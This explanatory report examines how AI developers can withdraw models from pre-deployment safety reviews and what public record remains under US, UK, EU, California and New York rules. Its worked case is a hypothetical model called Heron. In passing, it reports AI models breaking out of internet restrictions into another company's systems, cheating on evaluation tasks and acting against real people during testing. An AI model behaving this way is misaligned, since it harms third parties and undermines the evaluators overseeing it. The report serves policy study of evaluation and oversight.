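# Withdrawing AI models from pre-deployment safety review to avoid a negative finding

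## What is pre-deployment AI evaluation, and what counts as withdrawing from it?

Pre-deployment AI evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Safeguards are measures to stop users from getting that help, such as training the model to refuse and using software to monitor its conversations. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Some also let government safety institutes and private evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, test their models.

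These outside reviews are mostly voluntary, so a developer can usually leave one after entering it, and may want to if the first results look bad. Withdrawal means that the developer ends a review, or removes a model or a claim from it, before the reviewer has finished. Withdrawal is strategic when the developer does it to keep an unfavourable finding from becoming final or public. The public then has no negative record, meaning a document showing that a review found a problem or ended without a favourable result.

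### The safety institutes, and why they are not licensing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, has built up its testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Five companies have testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

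Neither institute can stop a release. Under a licensing system, a company needs a regulator's approval to sell its product, so it can't sell if it withdraws its application. In a voluntary review, the developer can decline to take part or withdraw partway through and still release the model the next day. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most cyber-capable models before other trusted partners get them. The order also rules out reading that invitation as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. British testing is voluntary too, though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*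 (2026).

AISI has not asked to be a licensing body either. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

### One review from start to finish

A review begins with an agreement on access, which settles what the reviewer may see, what the reviewer must keep secret and who controls publication. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. METR had obtained better terms earlier that year for a pilot with several companies, none of which had a right to approve the industry-level report. However, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant could withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information.

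The developer then supplies a checkpoint, one of many versions of the model saved during training, which may not be the version customers get. For o3-mini, a model from early 2025, OpenAI relied on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and two persuasion tests that used a near-final checkpoint, and judged that the conclusions still held for the launched version. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are ready earlier and resemble the final one, but concedes that nobody has defined how close the resemblance must be. Reviewers also ask for a copy with the safeguards removed, because a model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have carried it out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final checkpoint and a copy without safeguards, called the "railfree" variant.

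The next step is testing, for which AISI described three tiers in 2024. Light testing is automated, takes a few days, and produces a report within one or two weeks, but gives low confidence that testers have found the full extent of the model's capabilities. If light testing reveals something worrying, testers do a standard round, working on the model by hand for one to two weeks. Elevated testing can take several weeks and involves full teams of domain experts and sometimes trials to measure whether volunteers do better at a task with the model's help. The institute also drafts its report, including the kind of headline statements it expects to make, before it receives the model, so a written record exists inside the institute before anyone knows the result.

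The developer hears early findings well before the public does. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left six days to act on bad news. Early reporting is useful because it lets the developer fix the fault. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this process from the inside. From May to August 2025, AISI staff attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and met its engineers about once a week. They filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, OpenAI changed its systems, and the attacks resumed. CAISI, working on the already released ChatGPT Agent, combined two software flaws with an attack on the agent itself and could take over a user's session about half the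 time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Repair does not always lead to a clean result. AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds with OpenAI, and in every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests, and AISI's testers often developed one within hours. OpenAI disclosed these findings in its system card, the safety document a developer publishes alongside a model, and added that AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

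OpenAI still released the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of partners at the US government's request, but the release decision remained the company's. OpenAI also did much of the reporting. Its system card contains its own summary of METR's findings and a pointer to the full version. The institutes publish only part of what they learn. techUK (2024), a British trade association, noted at the outset that AISI would release only selected results, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

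The GPT-5.6 case is evidence that developers don't always hide embarrassing information. It also shows how much of the public record depends on developers' willingness to publish it.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

A developer can cancel the release and the review together. This may mean the review worked as intended, because the tests found a danger and the public was never exposed to it. It is also not unusual for a tested model to remain unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* put CAISI's total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased, and the figure doesn't indicate that those models failed. But two problems remain. What the reviewer learned about how the danger arose stays with the few people involved in the review, and the developer can keep using the model for its own research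 and operations. There is already evidence of the second risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how internal OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during testing and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Releasing the model without finishing the review is the clearest case of withdrawal, and it exposes the most people to potential harm. AISI tests in tiers, and an alarming result from the quick automated tests triggers slower, more reliable ones. A developer who withdraws at that point avoids the tests that would have settled the question, and can fairly describe the existing result as preliminary. A review that continues after launch is unfinished but not abandoned, as when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while promising AISI further work on it.

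Replacing the checkpoint and starting again is harder to judge, because from outside it looks the same as honest repair, in which the developer takes back a faulty version, retrains it and submits a better one. It becomes a problem if the record of the faulty version disappears, since tests are imperfect and repeated attempts raise the chance of a pass. Suppose a dangerous checkpoint has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If five such checkpoints go through independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Checkpoints of one model share most of their behaviour, so real attempts would be less independent and the gain smaller. But a reader who sees only the pass cannot tell whether it came on the first attempt or the fifth. The developer may also patch only the particular attacks in the reviewer's report and leave the underlying weakness in place, which is roughly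 what AISI's warning about GPT-5.6 implies.

A developer can keep the model in review but narrow what the review covers. It might drop a capability claim, which is a statement about what the model can or cannot do, or how well its safeguards work. One example is OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber capability, and another would be an assurance that a model gives novices no real help with pathogens. Or the developer might remove a whole domain, such as biology, from the tests. The resulting report can be accurate and still mislead, because the model keeps the ability that nobody is now examining. Even a narrow cut can hide a lot. AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about the rest.

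Finally, a developer can move to another reviewer. Using several reviewers at once is normal and useful. GPT-5.6, for example, went to AISI, METR, Apollo Research and four private red-teaming organisations. Reviewer shopping is leaving one reviewer for another in the hope of a better result. It works best when the second reviewer doesn't know about the first, which a non-disclosure agreement can ensure. It can work even when the reviewers are all competent and honest, because their tests differ. METR detected such an unusually high rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it did not consider its main measurement robust. AISI recorded attempted cheating in 12% of samples on its cyber tasks, slightly below the 15% for the previous model. Both results can be right, but a developer free to show only one could choose the more favourable.

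### What is not strategic withdrawal

A model can leave review early for quite different reasons. A developer may cancel it because it costs too much to run or because a newer model has overtaken it, or a technical fault may spoil the checkpoint. The reviewer may also stop testing. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test, and that it resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. Motives can also be mixed, since a bad early finding gives a developer another reason to cancel a model that already looked commercially doubtful. The order of events can help distinguish these cases. A withdrawal before any early finding reached the developer can hardly be a response to one, although the developer's own tests may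 have given a warning. A withdrawal just after an early finding is suspicious, but proving that the finding prompted it requires evidence of what the decision-makers were thinking.

Non-submission means that the reviewer never receives the model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep later models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. As with withdrawal, the public gets no British report, but with non-submission AISI has made no finding that could be withheld. A rule against withdrawing from a review would not prevent non-submission and might encourage it.

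If a report appears three weeks after a model's release, users cannot assess the risk they are running until then. If the developer sets no date for publishing the report, the delay is harder to tell from suppression.

With redaction, the reviewer finishes the evaluation and publishes it with some passages removed. This can be justified, since a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to remove sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. They would also have the evaluator state whether the cuts affect the conclusions. It is harder to classify a case in which the reviewer completes the work but the developer refuses to approve any publication, because the developer has not withdrawn the model, yet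 readers are as badly off as if it had.

### Why a missing negative record matters

Safety institutes still know what they saw in a model after its developer withdraws it from review. AISI says its work with developers has two purposes, informing governments and helping developers strengthen their systems, so officials may know about a problem that the public does not. That limits the damage from a hidden withdrawal, at least where the reviewer is a government body.

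Users are in a worse position. A business that connects a model to its email and payment systems has to decide how far to trust it, and a weakness like the one CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would matter directly to that decision. If the business isn't told about the weakness, it has no reason to hold back. Other developers also miss a warning. If one company's training method produced a model that deceives its testers, a competitor may spend months arriving at the same result.

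When a developer withdraws a model from review, other evaluators lose information they could use in their own tests. Because METR published the problems it had evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluators who run software tasks now know to check for cheating before trusting a score. If the review had ended without a published account, the next evaluator might have accepted an inflated score.

Lawmakers need the record to judge whether voluntary testing works. In July 2026 Narayan pointed out to Parliament that AISI already receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That covers only reviews that began. Parliament could better judge whether it needs a statute if it knew how many reviews ended early and after what findings, but it can't find this out if developers withdraw silently.

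## What public record remains today when a developer withdraws a model?

In this hypothetical case, a large Californian company develops a model called Heron. The company sells its products in Europe and lets the American and British safety institutes test its models. Training Heron took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, enough to bring it under California's rules for the most advanced models. Three weeks before the planned launch, the reviewers report that Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software, and that testers got past its safeguards within hours. The company withdraws Heron from every review and can now shelve it, keep it for its own staff, or launch it anyway.

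If the company shelves Heron, no arrangement in force in December 2026 requires anyone to tell the public that the reviews took place. If staff keep using the model, Californian officials may receive a confidential summary of the risks. The public learns the most if the company launches Heron, because European and Californian law both then require safety reports, but the company writes those reports itself.

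### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI, gives federal officials two ways to learn about Heron. The first is a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, sets a threshold on the test and designates models above it as "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers can't opt out of this assessment and may never hear of it, because officials share the results only "as appropriate". The second is the 30-day access that a developer can voluntarily give officials before a covered model goes to "trusted partners", the selected organisations that get advanced models early.

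The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, but the company has already given that help by the time it withdraws Heron. The order doesn't tell the NSA to discard a result when a developer leaves, so the government would probably still know how well Heron can hack, but the public would not. The text in the Federal Register makes the benchmark classified and subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. It doesn't require anyone to publish a submission, a result or a withdrawal.

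Outsiders can't check the result either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. If the NSA has wrongly placed Heron above or below the threshold, the order provides no independent assessor to catch the mistake.

The order left the working details to a framework, which the administration finished by its 1 August deadline and chose not to publish. The order doesn't designate the framework as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official in August who described it as unclassified but said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but smaller developers were less informed. Fortune's *Washington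 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people briefed at White House meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, meaning the developer doesn't release the model itself for others to run, and must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who opened it. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to the public release.

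The reported logs would give officials or auditors dated evidence that Heron's review had begun, even if the company later denied it, but only if someone keeps them after the withdrawal. The framework also reportedly excludes open models, so the company could in principle take Heron out of its scope by deciding to release the model openly. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

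*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that by September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish its AI framework. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, had requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The organisation sued on 1 September, arguing that the executive branch was helping to decide which products companies could release, and to which customers, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government's first response was 132 pages long, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in it.

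The government disclosed less in its second response. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, describes the government's letter of 30 October and the attached index. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. They were the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies, almost all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal deliberation. It applied the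 national security exemption, which covers only classified material, to the framework and other records. The government therefore now appears to treat the framework as classified, although an official had referred to it as unclassified in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the grounds for withholding.

The indexed messages about trusted partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were already clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. These dates are evidence of a working scheme, but they contain no information about failures.

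Even if Protect Democracy obtained every record it requested, Heron's withdrawal might not come to light. By mid-September the organisation had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. None of these is a list of the models developers submitted. Heron might appear in a message about trusted partners, but not if it withdrew before officials chose any. Someone could file a new request for records of submissions and withdrawals, but the government would probably resist it on the same grounds of national security and commercial confidentiality.

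Because the order rules out licensing, the company could still launch Heron, but it would risk a forced shutdown. Aldane's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that Anthropic disabled access to its latest Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 after the administration ordered it to. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, suggests that they consider how this kind of intervention affects companies' compliance. A company that fears a shutdown has a reason to finish its review and fix the fault, but it also has a reason to keep officials from seeing the fault.

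The order doesn't limit the company's internal use of Heron. The reported framework would restrict employees' access to a model during the review, though Axios' account doesn't make clear whose employees. That restriction would presumably end when the review does. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked the Treasury in August about federal oversight of models that companies haven't released. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), his letter followed several incidents involving such models. In one, the intrusion at Hugging Face, nobody identified an OpenAI model as responsible for several days.

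### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI tests models under separate agreements with developers. These cover testing before and after release, so CAISI could examine Heron again if the company launched it. According to NIST, the agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part. NIST says the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, regularly gives feedback on the work. A bad early finding about Heron could therefore reach quite a few officials before the company withdrew the model.

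The public would learn very little about a withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

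CAISI published some of its evaluations until June 2026. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and sharing its work with other agencies.

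Despite the pause, the American and British institutes jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and its developer, Moonshot AI, is not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements. The report therefore shows that CAISI could still publish after June, but it does not show that CAISI would publish a finding about a model an American company had submitted in confidence.

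Members of both parties have objected to the pause. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science office to let CAISI resume publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Democratic Representative Ro Khanna pressed the Commerce Secretary about CAISI no longer publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would let political appointees alter or mute findings, while other observers thought it might bring the centre more influence and money.

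The pause also makes withdrawals harder to detect. When CAISI published reports, the lack of one for a model known to be in testing was weak evidence that something unusual had happened. Now that CAISI publishes almost nothing about American models, outsiders can't tell a completed review from an abandoned one.

### The September accord and bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

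An auditor with full access to the company's records could find out that it had submitted Heron for review and then withdrawn it. It isn't settled whether the auditor would look for this or whom it would tell. ABC News noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. For now, the accord means more people might learn of Heron's withdrawal, but it gives the public no known right to be told. It also doesn't require the company to get approval for a launch.

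Congress has not made pre-release testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would forbid them to deploy a system without complying. The Act would bar the company from leaving the programme and launching Heron anyway. The company could still shelve the model, and whether the public heard of it would then depend on what the department chose to publish.

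### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers of its own, so it can't require a developer to submit a model or finish a review. The government's published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are non-binding statements of intended cooperation, and they don't disclose which models AISI is testing at a given time.

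AISI has more freedom to publish than CAISI now has, and it uses that freedom selectively. Its reports on named models have tended to follow a launch. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after its release and of OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after its release. If the company cancels Heron's launch, AISI won't have its usual occasion for publishing a report. It could still use the results in a wider study. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems to describe how capabilities were changing. Such a report could include a withdrawn model's score in its trend data without telling readers the model's name or how its review ended.

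The developer may also publish AISI's findings, as OpenAI did with the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6. But a company that shelves Heron has no system card to report the finding in. If it launches Heron, no British rule requires it to disclose that it ended the review early.

People can also request AISI's records, including drafts of unfinished reports, under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, because AISI belongs to a government department. A request for the Heron report would face serious obstacles, because the Act has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence by someone outside government. For the first two, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. A request for the number of reviews that developers had ended early might have a better chance, because a single total needn't identify a company or reveal an attack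 method. Officials could still refuse, especially if there are so few developers that readers could guess which one had withdrawn.

### The European Union

European law comes closest to recording that a model exists before anyone knows its test results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Heron's training used at least ten times that many. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the company planned to sell Heron in Europe, the Commission's AI Office should therefore have heard of the model months before the early finding.

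That notification is a limited safeguard against hidden withdrawals. It concerns computing power, so the AI Office doesn't learn from it whether a safety institute has begun a review or what the institute has found. It also goes to officials rather than the public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to commercial confidentiality, but the list needn't contain any test results.

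The company's legal duties are less clear if it never launches Heron. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. It also exempts research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, a company that shelves Heron owes the AI Office nothing further about it. However, according to recital 97, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the Act, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The sentence just before this excuses some models that companies use purely internally, so a regulator could cite the recital to claim authority over Heron if the company kept it for its own staff. The company would reply that a recital can't create a duty missing from the articles. The dispute matters most for internal use because the model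 keeps running and can still cause harm.

Providers have firmer duties when they launch a model in Europe. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out these duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the full code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, describing the model, their assessment of its systemic risks and the measures they have taken against them. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one.

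The company's report might not reveal that it had pulled Heron out of earlier reviews. Under the Code, the company should include any available reports by independent external evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. But an abandoned review may never have produced a report, and a non-disclosure agreement may keep notes of the early finding out of the submission. The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, which would be hard to do honestly without addressing a recent finding that Heron could exploit unknown software flaws. The AI Office can also demand further information and run its own evaluation of the model. A launch therefore gives European officials a fair chance of discovering the problem if they ask the right questions.

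The public sees much less than officials do. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the Model Report only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material from the summary. Officials who receive the full report must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

Europe would also have the strongest formal control over the company's launch. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require a provider to get the Commission's approval before launching, so these powers would mostly apply after Heron went on sale.

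### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Heron's developer exceeds both thresholds.

Most of the public disclosure depends on how the law defines "deploy". A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to someone whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so handing Heron to CAISI, AISI or METR is not deployment. Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party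 evaluators were involved. If the company shelves Heron, it never has to write that report.

If the company launches Heron after leaving the reviews, the report becomes due, and omitting the abandoned reviews would be awkward. A sentence such as "external evaluators tested the model" might be true but still mislead readers. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But under the law, a developer has to disclose the extent of the evaluators' involvement, not their own words, and the results only of assessments made under its published safety framework. The company could argue that an institute's preliminary finding wasn't one of those assessments. Its argument would be stronger if it retrained Heron and launched a different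 checkpoint, because it could then say that the finding concerned a model it never deployed.

SB 53 has separate rules for internal use, so cancelling the launch doesn't end all of the company's duties. The company must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. If engineers kept using Heron to write code, such an assessment should include the finding about its hacking ability. The public couldn't read the summary, because the law exempts it from California's public records act. The company also has to summarise only the assessments it has made, so if an assessment lacks detail, the summary will too.

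The law's incident-reporting rules would not cover a tester's early finding that Heron could break into computers, because the finding is not a "critical safety incident", which a developer must generally report within 15 days. The definition covers certain events that cause injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. It excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it.

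An employee might still report the withdrawal. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who knew that the company had withdrawn Heron and was preparing to launch it could use that protection, but going to a journalist would be legally riskier.

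New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the state amended in 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that prohibition and largely follows California's, requiring a public report when a developer deploys a model. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, less than California allows, and creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. A company that shelved Heron in January 2027 would avoid the public report in New York, as it would in California.

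### Private evaluators

When a private evaluator tests a model, what the public can learn depends on the contract. Suppose METR had tested Heron on the terms it accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the company withdrew the model, its communications and legal staff would have little reason to approve a post explaining why. Under the terms of METR's pilot with several companies, the company could have left without a public statement. In either case, METR might be unable to disclose what it found.

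A more recent METR review shows how a developer can control evidence without ending the review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR still published its conclusion and disclosed the redactions. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Readers can't check all the evidence, but they know that some is missing and can trust the conclusion less for that reason. If the company had silently withdrawn Heron, readers wouldn't know that any evidence was missing.

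### The answers for each arrangement

The table assumes that the company withdraws Heron after a bad early finding and before the reviewer publishes anything.

| Arrangement | Is the submission public? | Is the finding public? | Who controls publication? | Can the company launch? | Can it use the model internally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | No | No; the benchmark is classified | Federal officials, under nondisclosure terms | Yes, but the government has made one developer suspend released models | Yes |
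| CAISI agreements | Not normally | No; CAISI has largely stopped publishing | The administration and the terms of each agreement | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | No known duty to disclose it | No known duty to disclose it | Unsettled; control standards are due on 31 January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| AISI | Only if AISI or the company discloses it | Only if AISI or the company discloses it, or a freedom of information request succeeds | AISI, within its confidentiality terms | Yes | Yes |
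| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No; the AI Office should know that the model exists, but not that a review began | Not if shelved; after a launch, possibly in a public summary | The company writes the report and officials keep the full version confidential | Yes, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model | Yes, though it is unclear which duties apply |
| California's SB 53 | Not if shelved; a launch report must describe evaluators' involvement | Not if shelved; a launch report must summarise the company's own assessments | The company, which may redact sensitive material | Yes | Yes, with confidential risk summaries to the state |
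| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | The company | Yes | Yes, under duties close to California's |
| Private evaluator on terms like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol | Only with the company's approval | Only with the company's approval | The company | Yes | Yes |

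## When does withdrawal pay, and what can outsiders infer from silence?

After the reviewers share their early finding, Heron's developer must decide whether to finish the review or withdraw. Withdrawing makes sense if the company expects to do better with no final report than with the one it is likely to get, which depends partly on what customers and officials conclude when no report appears. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends applying their results to AI evaluations, but warns that AI may differ enough from other things people test to need its own study.

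### The developer's choice after an early finding

Let p be the developer's estimate, once it has heard the early finding, of the chance that the final report will be favourable. Launching with a favourable report is worth G to the company, and an unfavourable report leaves it with B. B can be well above zero, because in a voluntary review the company may launch Heron whatever the report concludes. On average, continuing is worth

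pG + (1 − p)B.

If the company withdraws, it can launch without a report, which is worth R. It loses D through delay, for example because it has to reschedule the launch or retrain the model. It also loses S in trust and sales if outsiders hear of the withdrawal and suspect the reason. If v is the chance that they hear, withdrawing is worth

R − D − vS.

The company breaks even when p equals

p* = (R − D − vS − B) ÷ (G − B),

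and does better by leaving whenever p is lower than that.

An invented example shows how much visibility changes this threshold. Suppose a launch is worth 100 with a good report, 20 with a bad report and 80 with no report, while delay subtracts 10 and suspicion subtracts 30. If nobody can detect the withdrawal, leaving is worth 70 and the threshold is 62.5%, so the company would leave even if it thought a good report somewhat more likely than a bad one. If everyone can see the withdrawal, leaving is worth 40 and the threshold drops to 25%. With an even chance of a leak, the threshold is about 44%.

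The value of launching without a report matters just as much. Under a licensing system that value is zero, so withdrawal spares a company only the embarrassment of a refusal. If refusal is a loss of 10 and approval a gain of 100, the company withdraws only when its chance of approval is below about 9%. A drug company therefore has much less to gain from withdrawing than Heron's developer does, which matters when comparing AI with the withdrawal rates of medicines.

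With these numbers the company would never shelve Heron, since launching with a bad report still brings in 20. Shelving becomes attractive when any kind of launch would leave the company worse off than not launching, perhaps because it expects lawsuits or an order to shut the model down.

The cost of suspicion is the hardest of these quantities to pin down, because it depends on what outsiders infer.

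### Why silence can amount to an admission

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a seller may gain nothing by hiding bad news. Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, calls this result "unravelling". Suppose every developer has a safety score from 1 to 10, with one developer at each score. Customers know that the scores exist, and developers can prove theirs at no cost. Customers first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or higher publishes. The silent developers now average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. That lowers the average to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then the one with a 2. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

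So if everyone knew that the institutes had a result for Heron, the company would gain nothing by suppressing it. People act on this kind of inference. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) observe in *Fear of Rejection?* that academics who want to leave a university but expect to pass a promotion review often put off resigning until the review is over. A developer with a sound model and a commercial reason to cancel it could likewise wait until the review is over.

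Dranove and Jin list several assumptions that full unravelling requires, and most of them fail in AI review. Quality must lie on a single scale, but Heron has separate results for hacking, biology and deception, so its developer could publish a good result and withhold the rest. Sellers must know their own quality completely, but early findings are provisional. Buyers must know how quality varies across the market, which is difficult when CAISI publishes almost nothing about American models.

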